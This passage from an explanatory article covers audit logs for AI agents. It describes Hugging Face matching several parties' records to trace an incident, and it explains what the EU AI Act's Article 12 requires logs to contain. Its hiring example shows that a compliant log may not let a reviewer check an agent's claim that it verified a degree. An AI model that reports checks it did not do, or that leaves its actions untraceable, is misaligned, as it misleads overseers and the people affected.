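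Hugging Face recovered much more by matching one party's records with another's. This produced the commands, times and effects that a reviewer needs to trace an artefact to an action. It depended on luck, though, because the company had to reach the agents' outside computer before the logs disappeared. Nian and colleagues list joining partial records from several organisations as an open problem, especially when no organisation is willing to show the others everything it has.

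### What EU law requires a log to contain

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

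The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems' logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so a company should check the current text for the date that applies to it.

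Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and reports that it confirmed one applicant's degree with the university. A log with the time of each run, the applications received, the rankings and any errors could plausibly satisfy Article 12, since it would help the employer notice faults and monitor the system. But a reviewer couldn't use that log to check the claim about the degree, because it needn't contain the agent's message to the university, the reply, or a link from either to the ranking. It also needn't show which version of a CV the agent read if the applicant had sent two.

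Article 12 calls for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A regulator could argue that an agent that makes claims about its own checks needs a fuller log than a program that only calculates a score. The text doesn't make this explicit, and it doesn't mention hash chains or an outside copy of the log. A provider who wants reviewers to trace claims will have to record the tool calls, file versions and checks voluntarily.
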